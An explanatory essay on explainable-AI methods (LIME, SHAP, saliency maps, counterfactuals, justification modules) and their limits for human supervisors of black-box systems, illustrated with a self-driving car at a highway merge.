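# Explanations, justification modules and disagreement alarms for black-box AI, and their limits for supervising autonomous systems

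## What is the black-box problem, and why might explanations help a supervisor?

In artificial intelligence, a black box is a system whose inputs and outputs people can see, but they cannot follow how it gets from one to the other. Most deep learning systems are black boxes. Their designers use a training procedure instead of writing rules. The procedure adjusts a network's internal numbers, often millions or billions of them, until its outputs fit a large set of examples. Such systems now read medical scans, steer cars, write text and carry out tasks on computers. The black-box problem is the difficulty of trusting, correcting or answering for what they do. One response is to build models simple enough for people to read. Another is to leave the system opaque and give its supervisor extra information.

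Suppose a self-driving car reaches the end of a ramp, where its lane merges into a busy highway. There is a gap in the traffic to its left, with a truck some way behind, but the car edges right, towards the shoulder. A safety driver sits at the wheel, ready to take over. The car's designers could have given her a display of the camera image that highlights the pixels that most influenced the steering. They could have given her a stated reason, such as "The car is moving right because a truck is approaching." Or they could have fitted a second steering system that receives the same images, and a warning that sounds when the second system would steer differently from the first, an arrangement known as "arguing machines". The warning would only draw her attention to the moment, without giving a reason.

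### Where the opacity comes from

The driver may be unable to understand why the car steers as it does because the manufacturer keeps the software secret from competitors. A court or regulator can end that secrecy by ordering disclosure. She may also lack the training to read software, in which case an expert can read it for her. With a learned model, however, the complexity of the model itself remains an obstacle even after disclosure and with an expert's help.

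The driving network in *Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles* (Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the black-box problem. It was trained to drive from dashboard video. At each step it took in the latest four frames, each 90 by 160 pixels in three colours, or 172,800 numbers in total, and put out two numbers, an acceleration and a change of course. An engineer with full access can print all of those numbers and the network's weights, and could in principle repeat the arithmetic by hand, but no line in the printout is labelled "truck" or "end of lane". Kim and colleagues note that such a network has no explainable states or labels, and whatever it has learned about trucks is spread over many units. Nobody has ever known the rule this network follows, whereas somebody knew the rules in a conventional program before they became code.

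Opacity also depends on who is looking. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, distinguish the developer who cannot interpret the computation, the domain expert who can find no scientific principle behind it, and the ordinary user to whom it makes no everyday sense. They allow that a model may be a black box only for a time. Mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what a network's individual components compute, does make some models less opaque to specialists. But its results can be complicated, and a safety driver at a merge has neither a specialist's training nor the time to study them. The model can therefore stay opaque to her after engineers have come to understand it. Some philosophers, however, deny that opacity is a real obstacle to responsible control.

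### Explanation, justification and two ways to be good

In this field, "explanation" can mean either a list of the steps a program took or the reason those steps make sense. This distinction is older than deep learning. In *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs* (1981), Swartout discussed a program that advised doctors on doses of digitalis, a heart drug that is poisonous in excess. The program could list its steps, such as setting a reduction factor to 0.75 if the level of calcium in the blood was above 10. It could not give the reason for the reduction, which is that high calcium makes the heart more prone to the same dangerous rhythms that digitalis can cause. The programmers had needed that knowledge to write the program, but the program ran without it. Swartout compared this to baking a cake without knowing why baking powder is in the recipe.

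The list of steps is an explanation, meaning an account of what caused the output. The remark about calcium and heart rhythm is a justification, meaning an account of why an output is right or permissible, whether or not those reasons caused it. Swartout had explanations but lacked justifications. With neural networks, a fluent justification is fairly easy to produce, but the causes of the output are hard to find.

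In *Generating Visual Explanations*, Hendricks, Akata and colleagues (2016) openly chose explanations that people without technical knowledge can use over explanations of what caused the system's answer. Their system names the species of a bird in a photograph and adds a supporting sentence. A sentence about the causes might be "This is a Western Grebe because filter 2 has a high activation", which is of no use to a birdwatcher. They preferred sentences such as "This is a Western Grebe because it has red eyes". Red eyes do help to tell a grebe from an albatross, but the training did not check whether the classifier's verdict depended on them. It rewarded sentences that resembled human descriptions of the photograph, and sentences from which another network could work out the species.

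Researchers therefore judge explanations by two standards. Faithfulness is how well an explanation matches what actually drove the output, and plausibility is how convincing it seems to a person. An explanation can easily be plausible without being faithful, as the lane merge shows. The driver reads that the car is moving right because of an approaching truck, sees a truck in the mirror, and is satisfied. Later an engineer replays the recording with the truck erased, and the car still edges right. When the engineer then erases a dark, diagonal seam of tar on the road, the car moves left into the gap. The network had been steering by the seam as if it were a lane marking. The stated reason was plausible and might pass as a justification, since keeping clear of a truck can be a good reason to move right. But it was not faithful, and the driver who believed it will expect normal behaviour at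 the next merge with a tar seam and no truck.

A good justification therefore cannot replace an explanation. It may be enough to settle whether one manoeuvre was acceptable, but it gives little help in predicting the next one. Kim and colleagues similarly distinguish introspective explanations, which are based on the system's internal state, from rationalizations, which justify its behaviour afterwards. They argue that rationalizations can help passengers accept a self-driving car but do less to help anyone understand it.

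Plausibility is also much easier to measure than faithfulness. To get reference explanations for their driving network, Kim and colleagues showed people videos of human driving and told them to imagine being a driving instructor. One entry pairs "The car slows down" with "because it is about to merge with the busy highway". The people who wrote these sentences were describing other people's driving, not the network's, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the sentences are often rationalizations themselves. They tried to tie the generated text to the parts of the image that the driving network relied on, but a high score for resembling what an onlooker would have written is still mainly evidence of plausibility. Evidence of faithfulness has to come from a test like the engineer's erasures, in which someone changes the supposed cause and checks whether the output changes.

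An explanation can also be faithful without being useful. Parts of the digitalis program's printout recorded internal bookkeeping, such as moving a thyroid condition from one list to another. Those lines were accurate, but Swartout thought they were more likely to confuse a doctor than to enlighten one.

### What a supervisor has to do

A supervisor must notice that something may be wrong, judge whether it is, and intervene while intervention can still help. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight in terms of monitoring and intervening, and adds that intervening requires the understanding to recognise when action is needed and the control to carry it out. At the merge, the driver has to see that the car is drifting right, decide whether it is making a mistake or avoiding debris she has missed, and turn the wheel before the ramp runs out. At 100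 kilometres an hour the car covers about 28 metres every second, so it travels more than 80 metres while she reads a sentence that takes three seconds.

A disagreement warning helps a supervisor notice a problem, and a map of pixels or a stated reason may help her judge it, but none of these aids intervenes for her. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight creates an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do so.

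*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) replaces the usual talk of humans "in" or "on" the loop with a causal test. If no decision can take effect without the person's contribution, she is a gate. If the system proceeds by default and she can only stop or change what it does, she is a switch. She can be both in the same car. In the paper's example, the user is a gate for lane changes, because the car needs her confirmation for each one, and a switch for the route, because the car chooses it unless she overrides it. The car also brakes in an emergency too fast for anyone to correct it in the moment, so a person can at most adjust the braking thresholds beforehand.

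An explanation serves a different purpose in each position. A person who acts as a gate has time to read it in principle, though a car on a ramp cannot wait long. A person who acts as a switch has to read it while the car is moving and she should be watching the road. An engineer who reviews the logs the next morning has hours, and an explanation that was useless to the driver may show the engineer how to fix the fault.

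In any of these positions, the person may go along with the machine. In psychology, automation bias is the tendency to favour an automated system's output over one's own judgment or contrary evidence. It leads people to follow wrong advice and, because no alarm has sounded, to do nothing when they should act. Following wrong advice is called overreliance, and haste or lack of expertise can also cause it. A gate does not by itself protect against these errors. Baum and Laux count a mandatory sign-off as a gate even if it has become routine, so the person may sign without thinking about the decision.

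An explanation could help or hinder the driver's supervision. The sentence about the truck gives her a claim she can check in the mirror, but it also gives her a reason to stop checking. Making her suspicious of everything wouldn't help either, since she may cause an accident by grabbing the wheel from a car that was right. An explanation is useful only if it makes her better at telling good manoeuvres from bad ones.

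### From expert systems to language models

Early explanation facilities could show the rules a program was using, an advantage that later ones lost. MYCIN, a 1970s program that advised doctors on treating infections, reasoned with rules that medical experts had supplied. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, describes how a doctor could question it. When the program asked whether an infection had begun in hospital, the doctor could type WHY to see the rule in use and the facts already established. The organism was known to be gram-negative, rod-shaped and able to live with or without oxygen. If the infection had also not begun in hospital, then under the rule there was strongly suggestive evidence (0.8 on the program's scale of certainty) that the organism belonged to a particular family of bacteria. Typing HOW traced any established fact to the rule, or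 the doctor's earlier answer, that had supplied it.

These answers were translations of the rules the program was running, so they were almost automatically faithful, but not necessarily useful. When developers reused the facility in GUIDON, a tutoring program, it taught students surprisingly little. Some other programs displayed sentences that a programmer had written in advance. Swartout pointed out that these explanations might not even be faithful, because someone could change the code without updating the text.

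Van Lent and colleagues introduced the abbreviation XAI, for explainable artificial intelligence, in 2004, according to *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021). A programme run by DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, later made the name popular. By then the most successful systems were neural networks, which had no rules to translate. *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (Gunning and Aha, 2019) describes a four-year effort that began in May 2017, with eleven teams developing techniques and a twelfth studying the psychology of explanation. Some teams modified deep networks to learn more explainable features or generate explanations. Others built models with a readable structure, or probed a finished black box from outside and fitted a simpler model to its behaviour, as the LIME method does.

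The programme's stated theory was that an explanation should improve the user's mental model, meaning her working idea of how the system behaves. A better mental model should then improve her performance and lead her to trust the system when it deserves trust. The teams were to measure each of these, along with the user's satisfaction. The list of measures also included identifying and correcting the system's errors, which is the main reason a supervisor needs explanations, but labelled it "extra credit".

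A July 2021 slide deck posted by the National Academies summarises the lessons from the programme's user studies, which involved about 12,700 people. Users preferred systems that gave explanations, though that preference alone does not show that the explanations helped them. Explanations helped more when the AI was wrong, and they improved performance only on tasks hard enough for help to matter. The effort of interpreting them could also make performance worse. Druce, Niehaus and colleagues (2021), from one of the development teams, reported in *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* that people formed "fantastically wrong" ideas of how an AI works and that these were often hard to correct.

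Criticism has since grown. Afroogh and colleagues argue that explaining black boxes after the fact is paradoxical. If a simpler substitute model matched the original completely, they reason, the original would not be a black box, so any substitute must be unfaithful or of unknown faithfulness. This argument is strong against claims to have explained a whole model, but weaker against a modest claim about one decision. The engineer who erased the tar seam, for example, learned something true about the car's steering without reproducing the network.

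When asked why it gave an answer, a language model will produce a fluent reason in any style, and many models also write out a chain of thought, a passage of reasoning text, before they answer. Although these explanations look like MYCIN's, they are also outputs of the black box and need checking like any others, whereas MYCIN answered WHY by printing the rule it was using.

### Four assumptions

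Expecting an explanation to help the safety driver involves four assumptions. The first is that the explanation is accurate, so it identifies the tar seam if the seam caused the car to steer. The second is that she understands it, and doesn't take a bright patch on the road as proof that the car has detected an obstacle there. The third is that she uses it to catch errors rather than just feeling more comfortable with what the car is doing. The fourth is that she has time to act on it before the ramp ends.

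The chain is demanding because all four assumptions have to hold in the same case. If each held nine times in ten, independently of the others, all four would hold only about two times in three. A disagreement warning requires less understanding from the driver, since there is no explanation to interpret, but it works only if the second system steers differently when the first one is wrong. If both systems mistake the tar seam for a lane marking, the driver gets no warning.

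## How do after-the-fact explanation methods work, and how accurate are they?

Whether the safety driver's display highlights the tar seam depends on the explanation method. Post-hoc methods explain a particular output of a finished model. Most use feature attribution, which assigns a score to each feature of the input, such as a patch of an image, a word or an applicant's income. LIME, Shapley values and saliency maps all do this. A counterfactual explanation instead describes a change to the input that would have changed the output.

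It is hard to check whether an attribution is faithful because, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out, there is no ground-truth attribution to compare it with. Researchers have therefore tested the methods on simple models whose workings they knew and on networks they had deliberately scrambled. They have also compared the methods' results with one another and with what happens when they change the input.

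### LIME

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. LIME needs only the ability to run a model many times, not access to its internals.

To explain why the car drifted right, an engineer using LIME would divide the camera image into patches of similar neighbouring pixels. The software would make thousands of copies, each with a random selection of patches greyed out, and run the steering network on every copy. Some copies would keep the truck but lose the tar seam, and others the reverse. Finally, the software would fit a linear model to the results, with copies that closely resemble the original image counting more. This model predicts the steering by adding up one weight for each visible patch, so a person can read it. If the steering swings left whenever the seam is grey, the seam gets a large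 weight.

Write f for the black box and g for the simple model. LIME picks the g that minimises

L(f, g, π) + Ω(g), where L(f, g, π) = Σ π(z) × [f(z) − g(z)]²

Here z is one altered copy, and the sum runs over all of them. The squared bracket contains the difference between the two models' outputs on that copy, and π(z) is a weight that shrinks as the copy becomes less like the original. Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity. In practice, Ribeiro and colleagues limited the number of patches or words that could have a weight, for example to ten.

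"Why Should I Trust You?", the paper that introduced LIME, tested the method's faithfulness on classifiers that judged whether product reviews were positive or negative. Each classifier used at most ten words for any one review and was simple enough to show which words those were. LIME recovered more than 90% of them. It also exposed a fault in a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism with 94% accuracy. The words LIME highlighted included "Posting" and "Host", which came from the message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. On ordinary web pages about the two subjects, the same classifier was right only 57.3% of the time.

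Readable classifiers are an easy test, though, and LIME's inventors acknowledged its limits. If a network labels sepia photographs "retro", no single patch is responsible, so no set of patch weights can explain the label. If the network's behaviour changes abruptly among close copies of the image, a weighted sum will fit it badly. LIME can measure how bad the fit is, and Ribeiro and colleagues suggested showing users that figure. The copies are also random, so a second run may produce somewhat different weights. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warned users not to overlook this uncertainty, which a list of highlighted patches does not show.

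### Shapley values

Shapley values are a method from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, adapted them to machine learning under the name SHAP. In SHAP, the team members are the model's input features, and the winnings are the difference between the model's output for a given case and its average output.

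Suppose a hospital's model scores a patient's risk of a dangerous reaction. The score is 10 if she takes neither of two drugs, 30 if she takes only drug A, 20 if she takes only drug B, and 60 if she takes both. She takes both, so there are 50 points to divide between the drugs. Adding drug A first raises the score from 10 to 30, a contribution of 20. Adding it after drug B raises the score from 20 to 60, a contribution of 40. Drug A's Shapley value is the average of these contributions, 30. Drug B contributes 10 if it comes first and 30 if it comes second, so its value is 20. The two values add up to 50, as the method requires.

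With more features, the same averaging runs over every possible order. For a feature i among n features, the formula is

φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum covers every group S of features that leaves out i. The first bracket is the share of all feature orderings in which exactly the features in S come before i. The second bracket is the change in the model's output v when i joins S. With two drugs, the first bracket is always one half, which gives ½ × 20 + ½ × 40 = 30 for drug A.

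The explanation "A contributes 30, B contributes 20" leaves out something the doctor badly needs to know. Taken separately, the drugs add 20 and 10 points, so if they acted independently a patient on both would score 40. The other 20 points come from the combination. The formula gives half of them to each drug, and after that nobody can see them. A second model, in which the drugs do not interact at all, would produce the same explanation:

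| | Neither drug | A only | B only | Both | Shapley value of A | Shapley value of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs interact | 10 | 30 | 20 | 60 | 30 | 20 |
| Drugs do not interact | 10 | 40 | 30 | 60 | 30 | 20 |

A doctor who reads that drug A contributes 30 points may expect the score to fall from 60 to 30 if she stops the drug. That is correct for the second model, but in the first the score falls to 20. She cannot tell from the Shapley values which model she has.

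In text, too, a separate score for each word cannot show that a word matters because of its relation to another. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) gives the example of a fact-checking model that compares a claim with a piece of evidence, where the name "Rodney" matters because it appears in both. Some methods score pairs of words or longer spans instead, but the explanation quickly becomes long, since even 20 words form 190 pairs.

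The main argument for Shapley values is mathematical. Lundberg and Lee showed that only one way of dividing up the output meets three conditions. The scores must add up to the output, a missing feature must get zero, and a feature's score must not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other features are. This is a good reason to use Shapley values if one has to divide an output into separate shares, but it does not show that separate shares describe well what the model does.

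Calculating SHAP values exactly requires the model's output for every group of features, which means 4 groups for two features but more than a million for twenty. SHAP therefore estimates the values from a sample of groups. One version, Kernel SHAP, does this with the same kind of regression as LIME but with different weights. Most models also cannot run with a feature missing, such as an applicant's age or income, so SHAP fills the gap with values from other people in the data and averages the results. The usual shortcut treats the features as independent, so the software may run the model on impossible combinations, such as a 19-year-old with thirty years of work experience.

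### Saliency maps and the randomisation checks

A saliency map colours each pixel of an image by how much it matters to the output. The basic version uses the gradient, which is the rate at which the score for, say, "bird" changes when one pixel becomes very slightly brighter. The computer can find this for all the pixels at once by working backwards through the network. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) applied this method to image classifiers.

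Gradient maps tend to look noisy, and a gradient can be close to zero for an important feature if the score has levelled off. Researchers developed variants to address these problems. Integrated Gradients adds up the gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one and multiplies the total by the difference between the two images. Guided Backpropagation discards negative values as it passes gradients back through the network. GradCAM takes the gradient at a late layer and produces a coarser map of regions. Many of these maps looked convincing because they picked out the object in the photograph.

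In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether the maps depended on what the network had learned. They first replaced the network's trained weights with random numbers, starting with the layers nearest the output and continuing until no trained weights remained. In a second test, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network to memorise them. It matched the shuffled labels on more than 95% of the training images but did no better than chance on new ones. If a map explains what a network has learned, either change should alter it substantially.

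Gradient and GradCAM maps changed when the researchers scrambled the network, but Guided Backpropagation, alone or combined with GradCAM, produced almost the same maps however much of the network they scrambled. With Integrated Gradients, the positive and negative signs in the maps became unrelated to the originals almost as soon as the top layers were random. The outline of the bird was still visible, because the method multiplies by the image itself, so an analyst judging by eye could easily have accepted a map from a ruined network. Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps with the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without a trained model, and found them strikingly similar.

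Passing these checks shows only that a method's maps depend on the model, which is a minimal requirement. Failing them may also be weaker evidence against a method than it first seemed. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results depended on the images and the task. When the researchers built images containing several objects, only one of which determined the label, both plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation highlighted that object and passed the modified test.

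Even a faithful saliency map can show only which part of an image affected the output, not how the network used it. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, shows two maps of the same dog photograph that look almost identical, although one gives the evidence that it is a Siberian husky and the other the evidence that it is a transverse flute.

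### Counterfactual explanations

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed telling people what would have changed their result, such as "You would have got the loan if you had owed $1,000 less." The recipient does not need to understand the model, and may be able to act on the information or challenge it.

To find such a statement, the software keeps the model fixed and searches for an altered input x′ that minimises

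λ × [f(x′) − y′]² + d(x, x′)

The first term is large when the output for the altered input is far from the desired output y′. The second is the distance between the altered input and the real one. The software increases λ until the output is close enough to y′.

Wachter and colleagues tried this on a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade average and score on the LSAT entrance exam. The results depended heavily on how they measured distance. With a simple measure, the software produced a race value of 0.3, when only 0 and 1 had any meaning, and, once they had fixed that, a grade average of 8.4. They then scaled each change by how much that feature usually varies, using a measure that favours changing few features. This gave short, readable answers such as "If your LSAT was 34.0, you would have an average predicted score." For a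 black student, the changes given were a higher LSAT score and being white.

Anyone who can run the model can verify a statement like this by entering the altered values and checking the output. The statement is therefore true of the model, whereas a LIME weight may come from a bad fit. Another small change might also have worked, and might be easier for the person to make. A counterfactual that leaves race unchanged is not evidence that race was irrelevant, because the counterfactuals for white students did not include race even though the network plainly used it. The search also varies each feature as if it were independent of the others, although features are often related in real life.

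Counterfactuals are even harder to use for images, because the smallest change that alters a network's output is often a faint scatter of pixels that no person would notice, and the result is not a realistic image. Wachter and colleagues concluded that counterfactuals would need further research before people could rely on them for images. For the steering network, the driver might not be able to see the change in the closest counterfactual. The useful counterfactual, "the car would have moved left without the seam", involves a much larger change that somebody has to think of trying.

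### Methods that contradict one another

If these methods all recovered the causes of an output, they should agree. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work. Of them, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods conflict. One described a bankruptcy that counted towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against refusal in another.

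The team then compared six methods (LIME, Kernel SHAP and four that use gradients) on tables, text and images. One dataset came from COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to score defendants' risk of reoffending, and had only seven features. Even so, in 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the two methods ranked the features in roughly opposite orders for several defendants. For a classifier of news articles, the team compared the eleven words that each method ranked as most important. For most pairs of methods, fewer than one in ten of those words had the same rank in both explanations.

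On images, agreement between methods varied widely. LIME and Kernel SHAP scored the same large patches, and their scores had a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, scored individual pixels, and their scores had a rank correlation of 0.001.

Some of these conflicts do not involve an error. Suppose a loan model adds 2 points for every thousand dollars of income, and an applicant earns $30,000 when the average is $40,000. The gradient for income is +2, because more income would raise her score. The Shapley value is −20, because her income puts her 20 points below the average applicant. Both numbers are correct, but both appear on a screen as "the importance of income", so a supervisor who does not know the difference may draw the wrong conclusion from either.

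In an online study, Krishna and colleagues showed practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations. In 86% of responses, the practitioners either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or did not know what to do. Krishna and colleagues also cite earlier work showing that people can deliberately make after-the-fact explanations misleading.

### What attributions cannot establish

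A supervisor usually wants to know how the system would behave if something were different. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that SHAP and Integrated Gradients cannot in general show this, even for small changes to the input.

The proof applies to any method that is both complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the model's output minus its average output over a set of baseline cases. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the score it would get on its own. The proof also assumes that some of the baseline cases lie outside the neighbourhood in question, and that the model could be any of a wide range of functions, as neural networks can.

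Completeness causes trouble even in a model with one feature. The feature's score has to equal the output for this case minus the average output over the baseline. If the output and the average are both 60, the score is zero, whether the output is flat around this case or climbing steeply. If the model's behaviour then changes only for very different cases, so that the average drops to 40, the score becomes 20, although the model behaves the same near this case. Bilodeau and colleagues showed that for any behaviour near the input and any score, there is a model that has both.

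They state the result in terms of a test. Imagine using the scores to decide whether a model responds to a feature. Sensitivity is the guaranteed chance of correctly saying yes, and specificity is the guaranteed chance of correctly saying no. The theorem is that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A fair coin toss does just as well. So a positive score does not imply that raising the feature's value would raise the output, and a score of zero does not imply that the feature is irrelevant. Bilodeau and colleagues quote a study of cancer trials that made the second inference, taking Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility rules had no effect.

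These results describe the worst case, and the networks people train in practice might be easier to explain. To test this, the team trained ten networks on each of five tabular datasets and three image datasets. They raised and lowered one feature at a time by a tenth of its range and checked whether the attributions predicted the network's response. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME were sometimes much better on the tabular data, but every method was near chance on images. The networks were small by later standards, and the images were simple, such as handwritten digits.

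Some reliable options remain despite the theorem. All of these methods recover the model's behaviour if it is linear, and the gradient is reliable for sufficiently tiny changes to the input. One can also always test a feature directly by changing it and running the model again. Bilodeau and colleagues calculated that about 20,000 runs would be enough to find out whether a model responds to a small change in ten pixels, with no false alarms and over 90% of real effects detected, provided there is a known limit on how sharply the model's output can change. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features. The engineer who erased the truck and then the tar seam used this approach, but needed only a few runs because she already had a good idea of what to look for.

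### Where the methods stand in 2026

More recent tests on simple data gave better results, but not reassuring ones. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) measured the faithfulness of SHAP and LIME as a rank correlation, where random scores get about 0. On California house prices, SHAP scored 0.63 and LIME 0.71. On wine quality data, which has eleven chemical measurements that tend to rise and fall together, they scored only 0.29 and 0.31. All of these scores are far better than chance, but a ranking with a correlation of 0.3 will often put the wrong feature first.

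Correlated features cause a problem that better methods cannot remove. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking of them by importance can be faithful, stable and complete all at once. Suppose two measurements carry almost the same information. One training run may produce a model that depends mainly on the first, and another run an equally accurate model that depends mainly on the second. A faithful ranking has to put a different measurement on top for each model, but a stable ranking has to keep the same order for both. The only way to meet both requirements is to leave the pair unranked, which makes the ranking incomplete.

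The theorem is less of a problem for a supervisor with one fixed model, because she can give up stability and ask only about that model. But if the manufacturer retrains the model every month, an explanation she learned to recognise in March may be wrong in April, even though the new version is just as accurate. The theorem also matters to anyone who reads the ranking as a fact about the world, such as which chemical makes a wine good.

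Researchers have also begun applying these methods to the inside of language models. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (October 2026) examined 116 internal features, which are patterns of activity that researchers isolate in the hope that each corresponds to a concept. It compared the features' SHAP scores with what happened when researchers changed each feature's strength. SHAP had some success in identifying which features mattered most, with correlations of 0.26 and 0.28 in two versions of the test. It did not significantly predict whether a feature pushed the output up or down. The weights of a simple linear classifier predicted this direction better, with a correlation of 0.41. An engineer trying to suppress an unwanted behaviour would need to know the direction, because changing a feature the wrong way could make the behaviour worse.

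An attribution in 2026 is best treated as a lead to investigate. It can suggest checking the tar seam, as LIME's word lists led Ribeiro and colleagues to the message headers. An engineer with time to run a follow-up test can use a method that is right only some of the time. The driver on the ramp cannot run that test, so she cannot tell whether the highlight is wrong.

### Rudin's argument for interpretable models

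Rudin thinks explaining black-box models after the fact is a mistake for high-stakes decisions, and that designers should build models people can read instead. In 2018 she had already made Afroogh and colleagues' argument that a completely faithful substitute would make the black box unnecessary. She adds that a substitute that is right 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%, and the user does not know when. Using a substitute also means there are two models to check instead of one.

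A substitute model can closely match the original's outputs while using different features. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS scores, found that it depended on race, and alleged that COMPAS did too. Rudin replies that age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data, so the simple model could have used race to approximate a system that used only those two features. She considers it entirely possible that COMPAS does not depend on race beyond those correlations.

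Rudin says that black boxes are often no more accurate than simpler models when the data consist of meaningful measurements, although accuracy is the usual argument for using them. Her main example is COMPAS, which needs more than 130 pieces of information about each defendant. If clerks make a mistake in 1% of entries, more than half of the forms will contain an error. The CORELS algorithm produced a replacement only a few lines long. It predicts an arrest within two years if the person is a man aged 18 to 20, or is aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or has more than three prior offences, and otherwise predicts no arrest. On data from Broward County, Florida, its error rates were similar to those of COMPAS. But as Rudin acknowledges, COMPAS is a black box because its owner keeps it secret, and its documentation suggests that people could understand it if it were published, so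 the example is stronger evidence against secrecy than against neural networks.

Rudin also has a general reason to expect that readable models exist. Many datasets allow a great many models with nearly the same accuracy, and if those models are varied enough, at least one is likely to be simple. The same abundance of models makes feature rankings unstable. Finding the simple one can take a lot of computing and expert time, but Rudin considers this less of a burden than the harm from a flawed decision about bail or medical treatment. She proposes that nobody should use a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performs equally well.

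The standard reply is that no usable interpretable model exists for perception or language. Ribeiro and colleagues observed in 2016 that many of the best classifiers were not interpretable, which was a large part of why they invented LIME. A short list of rules works for assessing defendants because "age" and "prior offences" are already meaningful, but it would be useless for images because a pixel's brightness means nothing by itself. Nobody has written a readable list of rules that can translate a contract or write a computer program as well as a language model.

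Rudin accepts that vision is harder but does not consider it hopeless. She describes a network that classifies birds by comparing parts of a photograph with parts of training images, such as a typical sparrow's head or throat. It adds up the similarities to reach its answer, so the comparisons it displays are the ones it used, and it was about as accurate as the black box it came from. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) redesigned a common type of image network so that people could interpret it patch by patch. When the researchers randomised its layers, as in Adebayo and colleagues' test, the maps changed greatly, as they should.

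These designs make part of the decision readable. The bird network shows which two heads it matched, but it learned its measure of similarity from data, and a person cannot read why the two count as alike. The patch-based network shows where the evidence is but not what kind of evidence it is, a limitation that Rudin herself illustrated with the husky and the flute. Language models now do much of the work that people want to supervise, and no alternative of similar ability is even partly readable.

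Designers can still apply her argument to the parts of a system where it fits. In a self-driving car, a neural network could find the lane markings and other vehicles, and a short set of readable rules could then choose the manoeuvre. The car's display would show the tar seam as a lane marking, and the driver could see that this was wrong. But it would be no clearer than before why the network had made the mistake.

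## What does a justification module do?

A justification module supplies reasons for a decision made by a separate component, and may also check the decision against rules. Some modules are neural networks that learn to give reasons from sentences people have written. Others use logic to search a set of encoded rules for a reason that would permit the action. Both kinds can run on top of a black box without having to find out why it acted as it did. A driver, for example, sometimes only needs to know whether steering right is acceptable, not what made the car do it.

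### Learning reasons from people

*Attentive Explanations* (Park, Hendricks and colleagues, 2016) describes a network that answers a question about a photograph and then justifies the answer. One part uses the photograph and the question to pick one of 3,000 common answers. A second part then writes a one-sentence justification from the photograph, the question and the chosen answer. If asked what a man is doing, the system might answer "Skiing" and add that he is on a snowy hill wearing skis. It also produces two maps, each a 14-by-14 grid of weights over the photograph. One shows which regions counted most in choosing the answer, and the other shows which counted most in writing the justification.

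The training sentences came from people who saw a photograph, a question and an answer, and completed a sentence starting with "because". Other annotators did the same for photographs of 397 activities, such as mowing a lawn. The annotators were justifying answers supplied by people, without knowing what the network had based its own answers on.

Judges then compared the network's sentences with human ones for 250 photographs from each collection, without knowing which was which. They found the network's sentence at least as good in 33.6% of the question cases and 26.4% of the activity cases. The figures for an ordinary captioning network, which was given the photograph but not the answer, were 19.2% and 20.4%. The justification network copied 29.7% of its sentences for questions word for word from the training data. Park and colleagues suggest that these data were not diverse enough, with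 only one sentence per question. The activity data had three sentences per photograph, and the network copied 0.66% of its sentences for activities.

The two maps suggest how far a justification can differ from the basis for a decision. For activities, the map used to write the justification had a rank correlation of 0.37 with the regions that people marked as the best evidence, while the map used to reach the answer had a correlation of only 0.04. The network justified its answer with roughly the evidence a person would cite, but it had put its weight on other parts of the picture when reaching that answer.

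A justification module can justify an answer more easily when it is given that answer, even if the answer is wrong. Asked "Should we stop?" at a red light, the network answered no, "Because the light is green". The part that writes the justification had already received the answer "no", and a green light is the usual reason for not stopping, so it might have written the same words whatever the answering part had seen. Park and colleagues take the justification as a sign that the network had mistaken the red light for a green one, which would be useful for a supervisor to know. When the network wrongly answered that a swimming bear was eating, it added "Because it is hungry and likes food", which nobody could tell from a photograph.

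Hendricks and colleagues tested the effect of a wrong verdict on their bird system, which also passes its verdict to the part that writes the sentence. They gave that part a photograph of a cliff swallow and the label "painted bunting", a much more colourful species. The resulting sentence mentioned colours that were not in the picture. When they used the same false label with a photograph of an orange oriole, the colours mentioned were closer to the real ones, so the photograph still had some influence.

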